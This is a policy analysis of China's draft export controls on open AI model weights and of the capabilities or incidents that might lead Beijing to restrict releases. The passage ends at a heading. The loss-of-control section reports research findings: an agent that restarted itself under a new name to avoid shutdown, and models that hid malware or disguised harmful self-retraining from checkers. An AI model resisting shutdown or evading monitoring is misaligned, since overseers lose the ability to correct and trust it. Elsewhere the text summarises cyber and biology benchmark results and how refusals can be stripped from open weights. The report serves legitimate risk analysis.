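Active weights are those the model uses for each token. During training, each active weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more operations, for a total of about six.

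For example, training a model with 50 billion active weights on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion), about a tenth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. To reach the threshold, the developer would need to increase the training text to about 333 trillion tokens or, with the same amount of text, increase the active weights to about 556 billion.

A mixture-of-experts model can be well over the size threshold and far below the computing threshold, because all its weights count towards its size but only a small share are active at a time. Alibaba puts both numbers in its model names, so Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion weights, 95 billion of them active. For illustration, the table assumes 30 trillion training tokens for every model, a figure that does not come from the companies.

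| Model | Total weights | Active weights | Estimated training FLOP | Meets size test? | Meets computing test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Illustrative mixture of experts** | 2.8 trillion | 50 billion | 9 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| **Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B** | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| **Qwen3.5-397B-A17B** | 397 billion | 17 billion | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| **Illustrative model that uses all its weights** | 600 billion | 600 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | No | Yes |

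The formula works best for the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers often then train the model further by having it practise tasks, which can take a lot of computing. Even if officials counted this further training, the first model in the table would need about eleven times its estimated total to reach the threshold. A Chinese company with few chips is therefore likely to reach 2 trillion weights long before 10²⁶ FLOP.

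The American rule of January 2025, which the US later withdrew, set the same threshold of 10²⁶ but only for closed models, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. The Chinese ministries would also require licences for open releases, but would make those licences easy to get. Their size test would also cover some models below that threshold.

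A company could avoid the size test by keeping its model just below 2 trillion weights. The ranking test partly closes this gap, because a model with 300 billion weights would still be restricted if it ranked high enough. It is also the only one of the three tests that measures what a model can do, although a high overall rank does not mean a model is especially good at hacking or biology.

Ranking also poses a practical problem because a model usually gets a rank only after people can test it. K3 topped a leaderboard while it was still available only through an API, but a company that published its weights on launch day could argue that its model had no rank when it applied the rules. Officials could respond by using the company's own test results or by requiring outside testing before publication. Requiring outside testing would make the trade rule close to a pre-release review.

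A model's rank can also fall without the model becoming any less dangerous. If two American companies launch better models, the ninth-best model drops to eleventh and may no longer need a licence. Lifting the requirement makes sense if the aim is to protect China's technological lead. It also makes some sense for safety, since publishing a model adds less risk when better ones are already available to everyone. But better closed models do not have the same effect, because their providers keep control of them.

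### What counts as an export

How the controls treat a restricted model depends largely on how foreigners get to use it. The spokesperson told reporters that the test is whether restricted technology moves out of China. 谢 and 黄 reported the following distinctions, which would apply once the revised catalogue is in force.

| How a restricted model reaches people abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
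| **API, website, app or other online service** | Not an export of the model |
| **Lightweight version running on a user's device** | Not an export of the model |
| **New open-source release** | Automatic licence |
| **Installation on the company's own cloud abroad** | Automatic licence may be available |
| **Other local installation abroad** | Export licence |
| **Weights that are already public** | Outside the controls |

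The Chinese draft exempts online services. Moonshot could sell an American bank API access to K3 without an export licence, because the weights would stay on Moonshot's computers. Washington did the reverse when it restricted Fable and Mythos in June 2026, treating the use of a model on Anthropic's servers as an export (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

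That exemption is compatible with a concern about safety, since a provider can monitor an API and stop abuse. The treatment of open release is harder to explain this way. The spokesperson cited the automatic licence for a company's own foreign cloud as a case where the risk is relatively controllable, but publishing weights, the least controllable case, would also get an automatic licence. Moonshot would need an ordinary licence to install a new restricted model on that American bank's private servers, but would get an automatic one to publish the same weights for everyone, including the bank.

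The draft controls are stricter about giving a dangerous model to one identified customer than about releasing it publicly. A regulator concerned mainly with preventing misuse, or with keeping the weights from American competitors, would do the opposite. The best explanation is the one the spokesperson gave, that the ministry wants to support an open-source ecosystem. The ordinary licence would then mostly affect private deals, in which a company may also provide training methods and engineering help that it does not publish.

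The spokesperson also promised extra help with technology exports among members of the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. This could matter to a government that wants a private copy of a closed Chinese model or help adapting it, but it makes no difference to published weights.

### The reasons officials gave

According to CCTV News, the spokesperson said the two main reasons for controlling AI technology were to keep it *anquan* (safe or secure) and under human control, and to encourage open source and cooperation. Speaking more generally about technology, the spokesperson also mentioned preventing loss of control and "improper diffusion". The ministry described the revision as routine and not directed at any country.

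Experts who defended the draft in state media put more emphasis on China's economic interests. Cui Fan of the University of International Business and Economics told Global Times that regular updates to the catalogue help stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" cutting-edge Chinese technology. Cui also pointed out that the United States, the European Union, Japan and others control technology exports. This is a fair defence of having a catalogue, but it has little bearing on whether published weights belong in it.

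The design of the list supports both accounts. The ban on technology for generating malicious code targets a specific harm. The tests for large models pick out those that are large, expensive or highly ranked, whether or not they have dangerous capabilities. The ministry also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced, a criterion based more on competition than on harm. The same list includes solar-cell manufacturing, where human control is not a concern.

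Trade negotiations may also have played a part. Shortly before the announcement, Washington and Beijing had agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and begin talks on AI. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, warned that the draft showed how fragile the truce was and that Washington might retaliate, China Money Network reported. If Beijing later refused a licence for a flagship model during a trade dispute and the ministry cited safety, that would not show that safety was the motive.

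### Can officials refuse an automatic licence?

Catherine Thorbecke's column in The Straits Times is the main statement of the view that the licence would let Beijing cut off access to models. She argues that Beijing is making clear it has this power. She describes the draft as a surprise and reports anxiety that Beijing "may pull the plug" on tools people have come to depend on. On this view, it matters little how easy the licence is to get at first, because an official could later refuse one.

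Yuyuan Tantian, the commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, gave the opposite reading six days after the announcement. It argued that the real purpose was to draw a boundary, because the ministry had explained what it would not control in more detail than what it would, according to 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). The ministry did explain the exemptions in more detail, but this is weak evidence, because a spokesperson trying to reassure companies would do the same.

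People in the industry gave a better argument for the same view. In 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), the founder of an AI start-up that sells to foreign businesses said that smaller companies had previously had to guess where the legal limits were, which made many of them cautious abroad. An analyst at a large brokerage added that some foreign customers had been holding back because they were unsure whether Chinese models complied with the rules. With written thresholds, a company whose model has 400 billion weights and is nowhere near the top ten can show that it needs no export licence. Both sources were anonymous and work in a business that benefits from confidence in Chinese AI, but uncertainty does discourage companies.

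The ministry's wording leaves open whether officials could refuse a licence for an open-source release. The spokesperson said that automatic licences "and other" simplified measures would apply to such releases, and that companies would "basically" (基本) be able to export as soon as they filed. The spokesperson named no grounds for refusal but did not rule out refusals. If the final rules oblige officials to issue the licence whenever a company supplies the right documents, it will be little more than a notification, but if officials may examine the model first, it will be a review despite being called automatic.

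Even if officials could not refuse a licence, a release would not be guaranteed, because the ministries could remove open-source release from the list of simplified cases or move a class of models from the restricted part of the catalogue to the prohibited part. They have said they will adjust the catalogue as technology develops, but so far have mentioned only removing outdated entries. A formal change would be slower and more public than a telephone call to one company.

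Officials might also decide that a release is not really "open source". Moonshot's licence for K3 requires larger businesses to reach an agreement before they sell access to the model, and Alibaba has similar terms. Chinese officials use *kaiyuan* loosely enough to cover such releases, but they could argue that a company seeking a share of foreign revenue is licensing its technology commercially. That argument becomes easier to make as Chinese companies charge more for their open weights. Companies must already register licences to use Chinese technology abroad, and only an open-source release has a clear promise of automatic treatment.

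Beijing can already stop a release informally, so the word "switch" exaggerates the change in one respect. The draft would add a regular procedure, advance notice and a public legal basis. Moonshot would have to contact officials, who now need a reason to contact the company. The draft modestly protects models below the thresholds by confirming that they can leave China freely. The few models above the thresholds, which developers can now publish freely, would need permission that officials expect to give almost every time.

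### Releases since the registration duty began

DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered by 22 October and had completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to Yuyuan Tantian's account in 第一财经. The next day MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed the registration needed to publish and license "several" models abroad, some recent and some not yet released, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026).

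Registration took less than a week, so it did not hold these companies up. But they registered during the consultation, when the ministries had good reason to show that the system worked. Neither account names the models or gives their size. Because companies classify their own technology, a cautious one might register a model that meets none of the three tests. The registrations are good evidence that the ministry did not intend to freeze open releases in October, but they don't show how it would treat a model that worried it.

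MiniMax's notice includes unreleased models, so a company can apparently register a model before it has any public rank, and perhaps before the company has finished testing it. Early registration suits a ministry that wants to know which models are coming. It would be a poor basis for a safety decision, because officials could not judge the finished model's capabilities from a name and a number of weights.

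On 20 October DeepSeek opened the code of DeepInfer, its internal software for running models, according to a headline in 第一财经. Because that release was software, it is little evidence of how the draft controls affect weights. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released in early December, is also a weak test. It has 35 billion weights, about one fifty-seventh of the size threshold, so only an exceptional rank would make it a restricted model.

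Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were downloadable by early December, is a more useful case. If it is anywhere near K3's size, it meets the draft's size test, and its availability suggests that the authorities still accept China's strongest models being published. But Beijing had already accepted K3, and an improved version of a public model adds less risk than a model with a new and dangerous ability, which the ministry has probably not yet had to consider.

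### What the ministry could enforce

According to the summary of Khawam's article, export controls on published weights work only "at the right chokepoints". For the ministry, that point is before the weights are first uploaded. The draft does not apply to weights that are already public, including the copies of K3 on foreign websites.

The ministry is in a much stronger position before publication. Only a handful of Chinese companies can train a model with 2 trillion weights. These companies have managers living in China, depend on official goodwill for their other business, and publicize their flagship models widely, so the ministry would not have to search the internet for violations. Once a model was out, anyone could count its weights from the file and look up its rank, so outsiders would soon notice if a company had ignored either test. Computing is harder to check, because outsiders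 can only estimate how much a developer used.

A Chinese company might avoid the controls by publishing through a foreign subsidiary. It could obtain an automatic licence to install a restricted model on its own cloud in Singapore, and its Singapore subsidiary could then publish the weights. The technology would have left China legally, and the upload would not cross China's border. The ministry could prevent this by attaching conditions to the licence or holding the parent company responsible. The controls would be harder to apply if the subsidiary had trained the model in Singapore from the start, although Chinese engineers would probably have brought restricted methods with them. The Manus case suggests that Beijing still claims authority over a company after it moves to Singapore.

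Companies might be able to avoid the draft's control on new releases by publishing weights inside China. A company could upload its weights to ModelScope, a Chinese platform, and say that it was serving Chinese developers, even though foreigners could download the file within minutes. If only a deliberate transfer abroad counts as an export, the upload would not be one, and the draft's exemption for public technology would apply to the weights once they were public.

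The ministry can avoid this result by treating any upload that foreigners can reach as an export. It offers a licence for "open-source" AI technology regardless of where the company posts it, which implies that it already does this. A rule about exports would then also determine what Chinese developers can download. If officials refused a licence, the company could still give the weights to selected Chinese users under contract, but each new copy would make a leak more likely. An employee at one of those users could post the file anonymously, and the ministry could punish the employee but not withdraw the model.

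## Which capabilities could make a release unacceptable to Beijing

The draft export controls pick out models by size, computing and rank, which leaves open what a model would have to be able to do before officials refused to let a company publish it. Most analysts assume that Beijing would weigh the risk of a release against its benefits. Webster expects officials to step in "only when security risks that cannot be mitigated outweigh perceived economic and reputational benefits". The rule can be written like this:

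**Restrict if: added risk to China − risk that other measures remove > benefit lost by withholding the model**

The added risk is the marginal risk of one more release. An attacker who already has Kimi K3 gains only the difference between K3 and the next model. Harm to other countries matters in this rule only to the extent that it hurts China, but the damage to China could be serious. Webster thinks that if people blamed a Chinese model for a cyber catastrophe, the recriminations could resemble those over the Covid pandemic. The benefit of that release is also smaller than the whole value of open release, since officials could withhold one flagship model and let companies publish everything else.

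Nobody can put reliable numbers into the formula, so officials would act on their impressions of each term. Under the rule, if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the one before, no single release adds enough risk to justify stopping it, even though the total risk may grow very large.

Companies already reason this way. The American start-up Reflection AI published its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company compared Beam with other open models, including Moonshot's K3, to make sure that releasing it would not add to existing risk. So K3's release made Beam's easier to justify, and a Chinese company could now cite Beam in the same way. Officials who follow the rule are therefore most likely to act when a model jumps well ahead of everything already published.

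### Cyberattack

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3 together soon after its launch. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights.

They used two tests. The first, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Chrome. For each flaw, the model has to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, and it earns points for each stage it reaches. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best open model until then. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached that stage in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

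The second test was an attack on a simulated company network with about 20 computers. UK AISI and CAISI estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished it in six and seven.

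The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if somebody gives it initial access and tells it to. The simulated network was easier to attack than real ones because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a planted route to the goal. The overall estimate of K3's cyber ability is less certain than those for other models, since it comes from ExploitBench alone.

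K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. An attacker choosing between K3 and the American models would therefore find K3 more useful than the gap in ability suggests.

Chinese officials could have read this assessment before Moonshot published the weights. They would have learned that K3 was more dangerous than any earlier open model and much less dangerous than the best closed ones. Under Webster's rule, letting the release go ahead was reasonable, though nobody outside the government knows whether officials reasoned this way.

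#### Mythos as the reference point

People who discuss a future Chinese restriction usually ask what would happen if an open model matched Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and used it to find flaws that had gone unnoticed for years, including at least one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The few organisations with access could use it to repair their systems, and Anthropic later developed a less capable version for the public. Webster says the episode changed how the US government assessed the risk.

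Mythos was also the kind of jump that the decision rule would detect. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest advances since the institute began testing in 2023. In US CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Mythos Preview earned 57% of the points on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 earned 21%.

Z.ai closed much of that gap within months. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3, but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 was level with Mythos 5, a later version of Anthropic's model, at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but well behind at exploiting them (54.4% against 78.0%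 on ExploitBench). In a six-hour test of building attacks, it completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Z.ai also listed 2,436 vulnerabilities it had found in 269 open-source projects.

GLM-5.3's 54.4% is close to the 57% that Mythos Preview scored in CAISI's test. The set-ups differed, so the results are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that an open Chinese model had nearly matched the first Mythos at building exploits. An October 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its findings, gives a lower estimate, placing GLM-5.3's cyber ability level with that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos.

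Beijing has already allowed a "Mythos-level" release if the term refers to finding flaws, but probably not if it refers to carrying out a long attack from start to finish. Mark Witzke, the American scholar who predicted that China might find such models too dangerous to release, did not specify a test, and GLM-5.3 came close enough to that level that whether it qualifies depends on the test used.

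#### How far behind the open models are

Estimates of the gap vary because evaluators test different skills and compare different models. In April 2026, CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the American frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Most other estimates are shorter.

| Evaluator | Open models compared | Ability | Months behind |
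|---|---|---|---|
| **CAISI** | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 |
| **Epoch AI** | Best open models, January to May 2026 | Overall | 4 on average |
| **CAISI** | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| **CAISI** | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| **UK AISI** | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| **Epoch AI** | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

UK AISI had measured a gap in cyber capabilities of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap narrowed on its tests. Epoch AI uses different tests, so its later figure does not show that the gap widened again. UK AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how quickly open models will match Mythos's jump.

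The gap is larger for long attacks than for single tasks. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on the British institute's short tasks and nearly seven months behind on its simulated networks. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, also found that the model often completed the early stages of an attack but did not finish any of the long scenarios. A Chinese model that reliably finished such scenarios would be a clearer break with earlier releases than one that scored a few points higher at finding flaws.

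#### What an attacker needs besides the model

Webster argues that Beijing may tolerate more cyber risk than outsiders expect, partly because attackers need more than a model. Anthropic used skilled security experts and a great deal of computing, as well as Mythos, to find vulnerabilities. A Chinese release would make a difference only if someone already had the skill, computing and motive to attack China and just lacked a better open model. Webster isn't sure that such attackers exist.

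The senior engineer at Z.ai whom Cheung and Wang interviewed similarly argued that few people have the computing power to run the largest models at a dangerous scale. This argument is weaker now that an attacker can rent the hardware without owning a large data centre. CAISI, for example, downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on cloud servers. It used a compressed version, which needs less memory because it stores each weight less precisely, and found no significant loss of performance. UK AISI estimates that one full attempt at its simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices. Epoch AI also found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the best ones within a year or less.

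The engineer is still right that a large campaign costs far more than a single attempt, and a cloud company may notice a customer who attacks thousands of targets. But some serious attacks don't have to be large. In October 2026 Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and the model built working exploits from them for six releases at about $1,000 each. A criminal group could afford that, and a single flaw in a widely used program can expose many computers.

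Users also need less skill as models improve on these tests, which measure that skill. A model that can plan an attack, write the exploit and move through a network leaves less for its user to do. For now the user still has to choose a target and usually get past the outer defences, so Webster's argument applies better to amateurs than to experienced criminals.

Webster's other reason is that China was already badly exposed to cyberattacks. A hostile state with good hackers could spy on or sabotage Chinese systems before language models existed, so a better model changes the form of the threat more than its size. Chinese defenders can also use the new models to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

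That argument is convincing for the United States and other strong cyber powers. It is much less convincing for criminals and weaker states, which previously could not easily find new flaws in Chinese software. If a cyber capability leads Beijing to withhold a model, it will more likely be because Beijing fears these groups than because it fears Washington.

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Tom Uren, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), interprets the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can confine AI's hacking abilities to well-meaning users. If Chinese officials agree, they will see little point in withholding a model that is only slightly better than those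 already available, and will focus on defence instead.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Two of Webster's reasons for tolerating cyber risk apply poorly to biological risk. A country can't repair its population's immunity the way a company repairs its software, and an epidemic that starts abroad can reach China. A severe enough biological risk would therefore count heavily under the decision rule even if no attacker were interested in attacking China.

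Reflection AI ran the newest public tests of Chinese models in this field. It compared Beam with 12 other open models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max. Most of the tests came from SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent pandemics. All 13 models scored well above SecureBio's human experts on written questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, and several Chinese models were close to the top. Chinese models were also among the best on tasks that required software tools.

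Reflection AI acknowledges that a written test does not show that a model could help a beginner produce a weapon. For more direct evidence, the company gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, with ten using Beam and ten using K3. The exercise was purely on paper. An expert marked the plans and gave zero to eight of the K3 users and nine of the Beam users. Reflection concluded that neither model gives such people material help.

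The trial supports that conclusion only weakly. One K3 user far outscored everyone else and earned about 85% of that group's points. With ten people in each group, nobody can tell whether the model or the person made the difference. A median of zero is also not very reassuring if the worry is that one reader in a thousand might succeed. Reflection had no group working without AI, so the trial could compare K3 with Beam but not measure how much either adds to ordinary research. It also tested only beginners, and a trained biologist might get more from the same answers.

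Refusals are the weakest safeguard in Chinese models. SecureBio's high-risk set contains questions that a model for the general public should decline. In Reflection's comparison, no Chinese model declined much more than a third of them, while three American models, including Beam, declined more than 60%. Two other American models were as permissive as the Chinese ones. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models it tested, but less often than other Chinese models. The safety organisation SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

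Beijing could require better safeguards without stopping releases. Webster mentions keeping dangerous information out of the training data and training models to refuse dangerous requests. Chinese officials could add such requirements to their existing rules for several stages of development, and Webster thinks they may well decide that these safeguards are enough for China.

Refusal training is a weaker safeguard for open weights than filtering the training data, because users can undo it. Beam, for example, had the second-best refusal record of the 13 models but also the highest score on the pathogen questions, so anyone who removed its refusals would have a model with extensive knowledge of pathogens. Filtering out dangerous information before training lasts longer, but it also removes facts that are useful to vaccine developers. Reflection did not filter Beam's training data for information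 about particular weapons, but it plans to do so for future models.

Chemical weapons raise most of the same issues, and Huang Li's proposed list of models that developers may not publish treats the two together. Reflection rated Beam's effect on both as "Limited", meaning that the model does not materially add to the threat that comparable open models already pose, but this doesn't show that the existing threat is small. A Chinese reviewer using the same method would probably approve most new models, because K3 and GLM-5.3 are already public.

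Webster thinks that if researchers showed a model could help create a new pathogen, this proof of concept could "capture leaders' imaginations". Officials might then act before anyone had used a model for harm. Of the capabilities people worry about, helping to create pathogens could probably change the policy fastest, but public tests so far show only that the models contain the relevant knowledge, not that a beginner can use it.

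### Loss of control

Cyber and biological risks depend on a person who wants to do harm, but a model could also act against its users' wishes, for instance by resisting shutdown or copying itself. Chinese institutes have published several evaluations of this risk, mostly of open Chinese models.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes an AI agent that tried to avoid being shut down. The agent ran as an online service, and an outside process gradually shut down its copies. The agent first tried to restore them. When that failed, it started a separate copy of itself under a new name, outside the group that the process was closing. It did this in a test environment with ordinary administrator tools, so the case is better evidence that the agent would try to escape shutdown than that it could escape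 a well-guarded system.

A larger study came from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute in November 2026. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tested 13 models. Ten were open Chinese ones, including Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek V3.2 and five sizes of Qwen. The researchers argue that a model gets out of control only if three things coincide: it pursues aims that its users did not intend, it has the ability to act on them, and it can avoid detection. They measured these with 29 tasks and multiplied the results:

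**Loss-of-control score = misaligned motive × harmful capability × evasion of monitoring**

Because the scores are multiplied, a very capable model with hardly any misaligned motive still gets a low total. For illustration, scores of 0.8 for capability, 0.1 for motive and 0.5 for evasion give a total of 0.04. If the motive score rises to 0.4, the total rises to 0.16, even though the model is no more capable.

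The researchers then put the models into 400 simulated situations and had another model, GPT-4.1, check what they did. A case counted as a failure only if the model completed the harmful task and the checker missed it. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84 across the 13 models, so the score is a fairly good guide to which models are riskier. It is a rough guide to what a model will do in a particular situation, because the correlation fell to 0.57 for individual scenarios.

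In one test, DeepSeek V3.2 prepared to retrain a copy of itself on harmful data and made the work look routine. In another, the largest Qwen model hid malicious software that it should have deleted. But the instructions in these tests pushed the models towards such behaviour, and in the Qwen case they explicitly described the hidden copy. The results show that the models will carry out and conceal a harmful plan when someone sets one up for them, but they are much weaker evidence that a model would form such a plan by itself.

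Huang and colleagues also found that capability alone doesn't explain the risk. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had similar abilities, but Gemini failed more often. Officials who chose models to review by size or rank would miss this difference, so a safety review would need to test behaviour, as the Tsinghua team did.

The study's remedies are extra training and outside monitoring, and both become less effective when a company publishes the weights. But these results probably won't lead Beijing to stop a release soon. The failures happened in simulations, none of the models was as capable as K3, and Chinese officials can still reassure themselves that a runaway model would need a lot of hardware to keep running.

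### Threats to Party rule

Foreign observers often suggest that political risks are what would lead Beijing to restrict a release. Dissidents who run a model on their own computers avoid the filters on Chinese chatbots. They could use it to mass-produce persuasive material, find ways around censorship and organise people. A government that works so hard to control speech might therefore decide that open weights are too dangerous.

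Webster doubts it. Anyone trying to reach many people in China has to use platforms that verify users' identities and monitor their posts, so the authorities could probably trace a campaign whether or not AI had written it. Developers also train the models themselves to observe political limits, and the most capable models need expensive hardware. Webster adds that if discontent were too widespread for the state to suppress, the Party would be in danger with or without AI.

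The point about platforms is the strongest of these. Censorship trained into the weights is less of an obstacle because users can retrain the model, and a small model that runs on a laptop is good enough for a dissident to write a leaflet. But this also weakens the case for restricting releases, since millions of people already have such models and withholding the next flagship would hardly affect them.

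Chinese officials seem to deal with unwelcome content mainly by regulating services inside China. CAICT, the state-affiliated research institute, and the financial technology company Ant Group examined the reasoning that DeepSeek R1 writes before it answers. They found sensitive categories in 6% of cases and called this a "new type of content security risk", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. DeepSeek had already published R1 by then, and Chinese companies kept publishing reasoning models afterward.

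### Watching the leader's troubles first

Webster's last argument draws on several Chinese experts, who told him that if AI systems develop extraordinary dangers, the Americans will probably encounter them first. A country some months behind can see what goes wrong, then block its own next release or require a specific safeguard. Officials may therefore believe they can wait, which could explain why Beijing has published no capability limits.

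Waiting works only if the leader's dangerous capability becomes public. Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, but a company might keep such a capability secret to exploit it or avoid regulation, or might not know its model has it. When models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during testing, the companies noticed only days or weeks later, as Just Security points out, and China would have learned of the danger even later.

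The lag also has to be long enough for Beijing to act. Four to eight months is enough time for an official to call Moonshot, but not to pass a new law. In 2026 the Ministry of Commerce took about four months to go from meeting with companies to producing a draft of its export controls. An average lag can also hide capabilities that have no lag. GLM-5.3 was already as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, so Z.ai could not have relied on Anthropic to discover the problems with that skill first.

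This strategy is poorly suited to loss of control in any case. The Tsinghua study found that models with similar abilities can behave very differently, so a well-behaved American model does not show that an equally capable Chinese one will be safe. Chinese developers would have to test their own models to find out.

Finally, a warning is of little use if an equally capable model is already open. If Beijing withheld its own model, it would give up the benefits and attackers could still download the other one. In cyber, the strongest open models of 2026 were Chinese, so Beijing could have made a difference by stopping one. In biology, American open models such as Beam were about as knowledgeable as the Chinese ones, so a Chinese restriction would achieve much less unless American companies held back too.

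## Which incidents could lead Beijing to act

As far as outsiders can tell, no test result has yet led Beijing to stop a release. An incident would be harder to ignore, because it would have victims and officials would have to explain how it happened. Webster calls the Chinese response to such an event a "known unknown". Four kinds of incident seem most relevant: the use of a Chinese open model to attack Chinese systems, the use of one in an attack abroad, a laboratory demonstration that a model can help create a biological weapon, and an AI system escaping human control in any country.

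### An attack on Chinese systems

If criminals used the published weights of a Chinese model to shut down hospitals in several provinces, the victims would be Chinese citizens, so the government would have a stronger reason to act than if the hospitals were abroad.

Investigators might struggle to identify the model the attackers used. If the attackers rented computers from a Chinese cloud company, the police could demand its records. If they ran the model on their own machines abroad, investigators would have to rely on any files left behind.

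Even if the police identified the model the attackers used, officials would probably begin with arrests and emergency repairs, since restricting future releases would not remove the attackers' copy. Officials might still block the next model's release to show the public that they had responded.

Chinese leaders already worry about attacks of this kind, but so far they have associated them with American models. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, wrote about the dangers of AI in the Cyberspace Administration's journal. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not allege that anyone had used them against China. Chen also warned that countries with an advantage in AI might build closed-source ecosystems,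 according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), so he does not seem to be preparing the public for a ban on open models.

The first danger on Chen's list was political. Chen wrote that "hostile forces" were using generative AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply and in large quantities. That Chen put this danger first is some evidence against Webster's view that political risks are unlikely to lead to restrictions on weights, but the authorities could still remove posts that spread rumours much faster than they could change which models people run.

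An attack carried out with a Chinese model would make it harder for Beijing to present the danger as American. It would probably do more than any other real attack to strengthen the case for withholding a more capable successor, especially if Chinese investigators concluded that the attackers could not have succeeded with an older model.

### An attack abroad

Autumn 2026 provided a partial test of the second case. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC linked the attackers' lower costs largely to the spread of hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A hacking framework is software that guides a language model through the steps of an attack. The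 NCSC did not blame Chinese models in particular, but many of the best cheap open models are Chinese.

The framework that attracted the most attention, ARTEX, was also Chinese. A security engineer published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in the summer of 2026, saying it was meant to help organisations test their own defences. ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to outside ones such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack* (2026). Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) reports the FBI's warning that the tool lets people with minimal technical skill attack several targets at once, and that some intruders gained privileged access in under three hours.

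Attackers targeted at least nine South Korean banks from late September. They took the data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, according to the FBI alert reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Investigators also found ARTEX on servers used to target Japanese companies, according to eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026). In October, a group that the American security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China used ARTEX with DeepSeek against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. Most were only targeted, but CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers got into nine and continued their work there, according to KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026).

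#### Which model did the attackers use?

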